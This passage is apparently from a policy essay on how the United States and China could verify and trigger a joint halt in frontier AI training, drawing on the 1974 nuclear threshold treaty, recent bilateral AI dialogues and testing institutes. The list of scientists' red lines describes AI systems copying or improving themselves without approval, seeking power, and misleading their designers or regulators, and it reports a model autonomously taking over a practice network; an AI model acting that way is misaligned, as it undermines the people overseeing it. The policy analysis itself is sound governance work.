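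In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026) wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify a deal between the two countries. Chips that kept a tamper-proof record of their computations could expose a secret training run. Until such chips are in use, each government would depend on inspectors, informants or the other side's word.

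The leaders could also simply decide to stop training. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests this way in November 1958, without a treaty or inspectors. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing. Because the pause covered all tests, the governments didn't have to argue about how large an explosion was. A halt in AI training would be less simple, because nobody proposes to stop training every small model, so the governments would have to say which runs counted.

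Neither leader has proposed a joint halt, and the American side seems especially unwilling. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A better test would not change either man's mind about keeping the lead. The argument that a joint halt requires a capability threshold therefore holds only for halts meant to start automatically when a model becomes dangerous.

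### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 3 July 1974, is a close Cold War precedent for a threshold between rivals. It banned underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons of TNT, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The two governments agreed on the unit and the number, and both said they would respect the limit from March 1976, but they did not ratify the treaty until 1990.

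Most of the trouble was over measurement. Neither side could put instruments at the other's test site, so each estimated yields from earthquake-like waves that it recorded thousands of kilometres away. A common formula for tests in hard rock in Nevada was

magnitude ≈ 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

which gives about 5.7 for a test of 150 kilotons. But the rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy, while the rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is colder and lets more of it through. The same explosion there registers about 6.1. Anyone who put 6.1 into the Nevada formula would get about 490 kilotons, more than three times the limit, for a Soviet test that was perfectly legal.

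American analysts corrected for the difference but disagreed about the size of the correction. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Many seismologists thought the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit, and in 1986 the CIA lowered its estimates of Soviet yields. Critics suspected that the administration found the dispute convenient, since it wanted to keep testing and had little interest in stricter limits.

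The treaty's negotiators had foreseen the problem. In a protocol, each side promised to tell the other about the geology of its test sites and the true yields of two past explosions in each distinct area, which would have let seismologists adjust their formulas. But the two sides were to exchange these data only when they ratified the treaty, and the United States would not ratify until it trusted the measurements.

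A joint experiment helped to solve this circular problem. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada from close by, and in September American scientists did the same in Kazakhstan. The Americans favoured using a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. A new protocol in June 1990 gave each side the right to take such measurements at the other's larger tests. It also allowed devices that blocked the instruments from recording details of the bomb's design. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none, and it came into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

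This history partly supports the view that a trigger needs a trusted tester. The two countries had a physical quantity to measure, an exact number and decades of experience with seismometers, yet they still accused each other for years. AI testers have none of these advantages. American instruments cannot detect from afar that a model in a Chinese data centre has learned to hack, so testers need access to the model to measure its ability.

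However, both countries seem to have kept roughly to 150 kilotons for 14 years without a verification system that either fully trusted. One reason is probably that neither had much to gain from cheating, since a 200-kiloton test would not have changed the balance of power. Another is that they had agreed not to count one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations. A rule for AI could copy that tolerance, but a government will worry much more about a small breach if it believes a few more months of training could decide the competition.

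The treaty also limited the size of tests but did not stop them. A joint halt in training would require both countries to give up far more, based on weaker evidence.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the CAC, the industry ministry and the science ministry took part in supporting roles, so China also involved agencies with technical knowledge. The two sides differed more in purpose, as China treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans treated them as a specialised channel for managing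 risk.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree on this without testing any AI model because the statement was about how their own governments would behave. For the same reason, it offers little help in setting a trigger for a joint halt in training. It does not restrict training, and neither side can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check whether humans are in control.

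The governments held no official AI dialogue for more than two years after Geneva (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new one. The first exchange took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later, at their summit in Washington, the leaders announced another round for November and the channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although some experts valued the working groups that could stop problems from escalating.

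Bessent, a finance minister, became the main American voice on the dialogue. Before the November meeting he said, according to ChinaTechNews, that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That exchange would be the most useful item for agreeing on a shared trigger, because governments that compare their tests can begin to agree on a measure. But EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list testing among the subjects.

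Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military actions. Xinhua's account does not mention that agreement, and Bessent did not define "major". Neither account includes a test, a threshold or a plan to halt training. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

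Some Chinese commentators have identified the same gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the two sides will have no basis for later coordination until they settle what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviour is a severe loss of control. It also says they should decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. TC260's draft grading standard includes "major" as one of its levels but does not define it numerically either.

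Wang adds that if each government decides alone what counts as a serious threat to national security, it can demand explanations from the other while keeping its own incidents quiet. He writes that this is why China insists on reciprocity. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to addressing the missing duty to test.

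A halt also requires each government to be able to stop its own companies. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that China has asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. The question is fair, because the Commerce Department's June letter cut off access to Anthropic's models but did not stop the company from training new ones. China's published rules have the same problem, since they exempt models that the public does not use. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that an endorsement by the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" if no agency can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through.

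### Red lines without numbers

Vague wording can help countries reach an agreement sooner. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to warn others about a nuclear accident that could be "of radiological safety significance" to them. The convention doesn't define this phrase by a radiation level. Agreeing on a level might have taken years, and countries would have had no duty to warn each other in the meantime.

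That approach suits the incident channel between the United States and China. A government that warns the other about a harmless incident loses a little time and perhaps suffers some embarrassment. A mistaken halt in training would do more harm, because companies would lose months of work and each government would suspect the other of arranging it. A halt therefore needs a more exact trigger than a warning does. The two countries could begin with a loosely worded duty to warn each other, and use the cases they collect to write stricter definitions.

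Scientists from both countries have already agreed on loosely worded limits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, researchers including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China signed a list of red lines. No AI system, they said, should be able to:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
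- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

The list covers most of the dangers in the two governments' documents, so experts in the two countries do not seem to disagree much about what to fear. But the text does not make clear what would cross the line on cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra reliably took over AISI's hardened practice network. That ability alone could be enough to cross the line, or the result might not count because it was only a simulation and nobody lost any money. Neither government has treated it as a reason to stop training.

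The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments in September 2025 to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, the United States and China have published no such agreement. During the UN General Assembly in September 2026, more than 27 heads of state and government from other countries signed a call for AI to remain under human control, according to CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). Brakel welcomed the call as the first time heads of state had recognised that companies cannot manage these risks alone. He treats a deal that includes both China and the United States as still to be negotiated.

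The *Statement on RSI* (recursive self-improvement) addresses what the leaders' call leaves open. It objects that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits" on RSI, and asks governments to turn the companies' thresholds into a common threshold that an independent body verifies. Starting from the companies' thresholds is sensible because some of the drafting is already done, but it would not remove the uncertainty that METR encountered at Anthropic.

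Other proposals restrict what governments and operators do with AI, regardless of how a model scores on tests. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists a ban on AI in nuclear systems and a requirement for human control over consequential cyberattacks. The 2024 nuclear statement suggests that rules like these may be easier to agree on, but they would not set a threshold for halting training.

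### A tester that both sides would believe

National institutes have practised testing together, but without China. The United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, the European Union and five other members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. By July 2025 the network had run three joint exercises. The first used Meta's Llama 3.1, and the third examined AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. China was not a member and took part in none of them. A year later, the United States and Britain jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, without the help of any Chinese institute.

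Each country already tests the other's models separately, but on unequal terms. American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it as often as they like. Chinese testers can usually use the leading American models only through the developers' servers, with the safeguards on and the company able to see the questions. If CAISI announced that a Chinese open-weight model had crossed a threshold, Shanghai AI Laboratory could repeat the test, but it could not check a similar announcement about an unreleased American model.

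The NSA's classified threshold makes this worse. If Washington told Beijing that an American model had crossed it and asked for a joint halt, Chinese officials would not know what the test had measured or how far over the threshold the model was. They might wonder whether Washington wanted a pause because one of its companies had run into technical trouble. Chinese officials would face the same suspicion if they asked for a halt based on an unpublished test.

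Publishing the threshold would also make the test easier to game, and a precise description of the attacks that worry the NSA could show an enemy where American networks are weak. The nuclear negotiators faced a similar conflict between disclosure and secrecy, and let inspectors learn a bomb's yield but not the details of its design. The two countries could likewise publish the AI threshold and the general type of network, keep the exact machines and flaws secret until the test, and build a new version for each test. The practice network would be fictional, so they would not have to reveal the flaws in any real one.

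An experiment like the one in 1988 would be cheap to run with AI. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could both put GLM-5.2 through the same hacking test with the same number of tokens. Its weights are already public, so neither would have to reveal a secret. If CAISI measured 24% and the Chinese laboratory 18%, they could look for the cause, as the seismologists did, before anything important depended on the result. The exercise would also test how well the two staffs work together. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, expects cooperation to start with limited technical exchanges of this kind but warns that distrust could hold it back.

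A British or Singaporean institute could run the test instead. Britain's AISI has the experience, but it works so closely with CAISI that China might not regard it as neutral. Singapore has helped lead the joint exercises and has good relations with both the United States and China. Developers would still have to give a foreign institute their unreleased models, and neither government has agreed to that.

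### Which country stops first?

Even a perfect test would leave it unclear what a "joint" halt means. If China stays eight months behind, the gap CAISI estimated in spring, and an American model reaches the agreed threshold on 1 January, the best Chinese model would reach it around 1 September.

If each country halts only when its own models cross the threshold, American companies stop in January while Chinese companies continue for eight months and catch up. No American president is likely to accept that. If both countries halt as soon as either country's models cross, China has to stop while its models are still below the threshold, and the agreement freezes the American lead. Beijing would have good reason to see this as another form of containment, especially since the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

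The nuclear treaty avoided this problem by setting the same ceiling for both sides and letting each test up to it at any time. A ceiling on training compute would work the same way. American companies have more chips and might reach the ceiling sooner, but they would then have to wait while Chinese companies caught up in compute. The United States would still give something up, but it would know beforehand how much. That makes compute a more likely basis than hacking scores for a first joint limit, even though it is a worse measure of danger.
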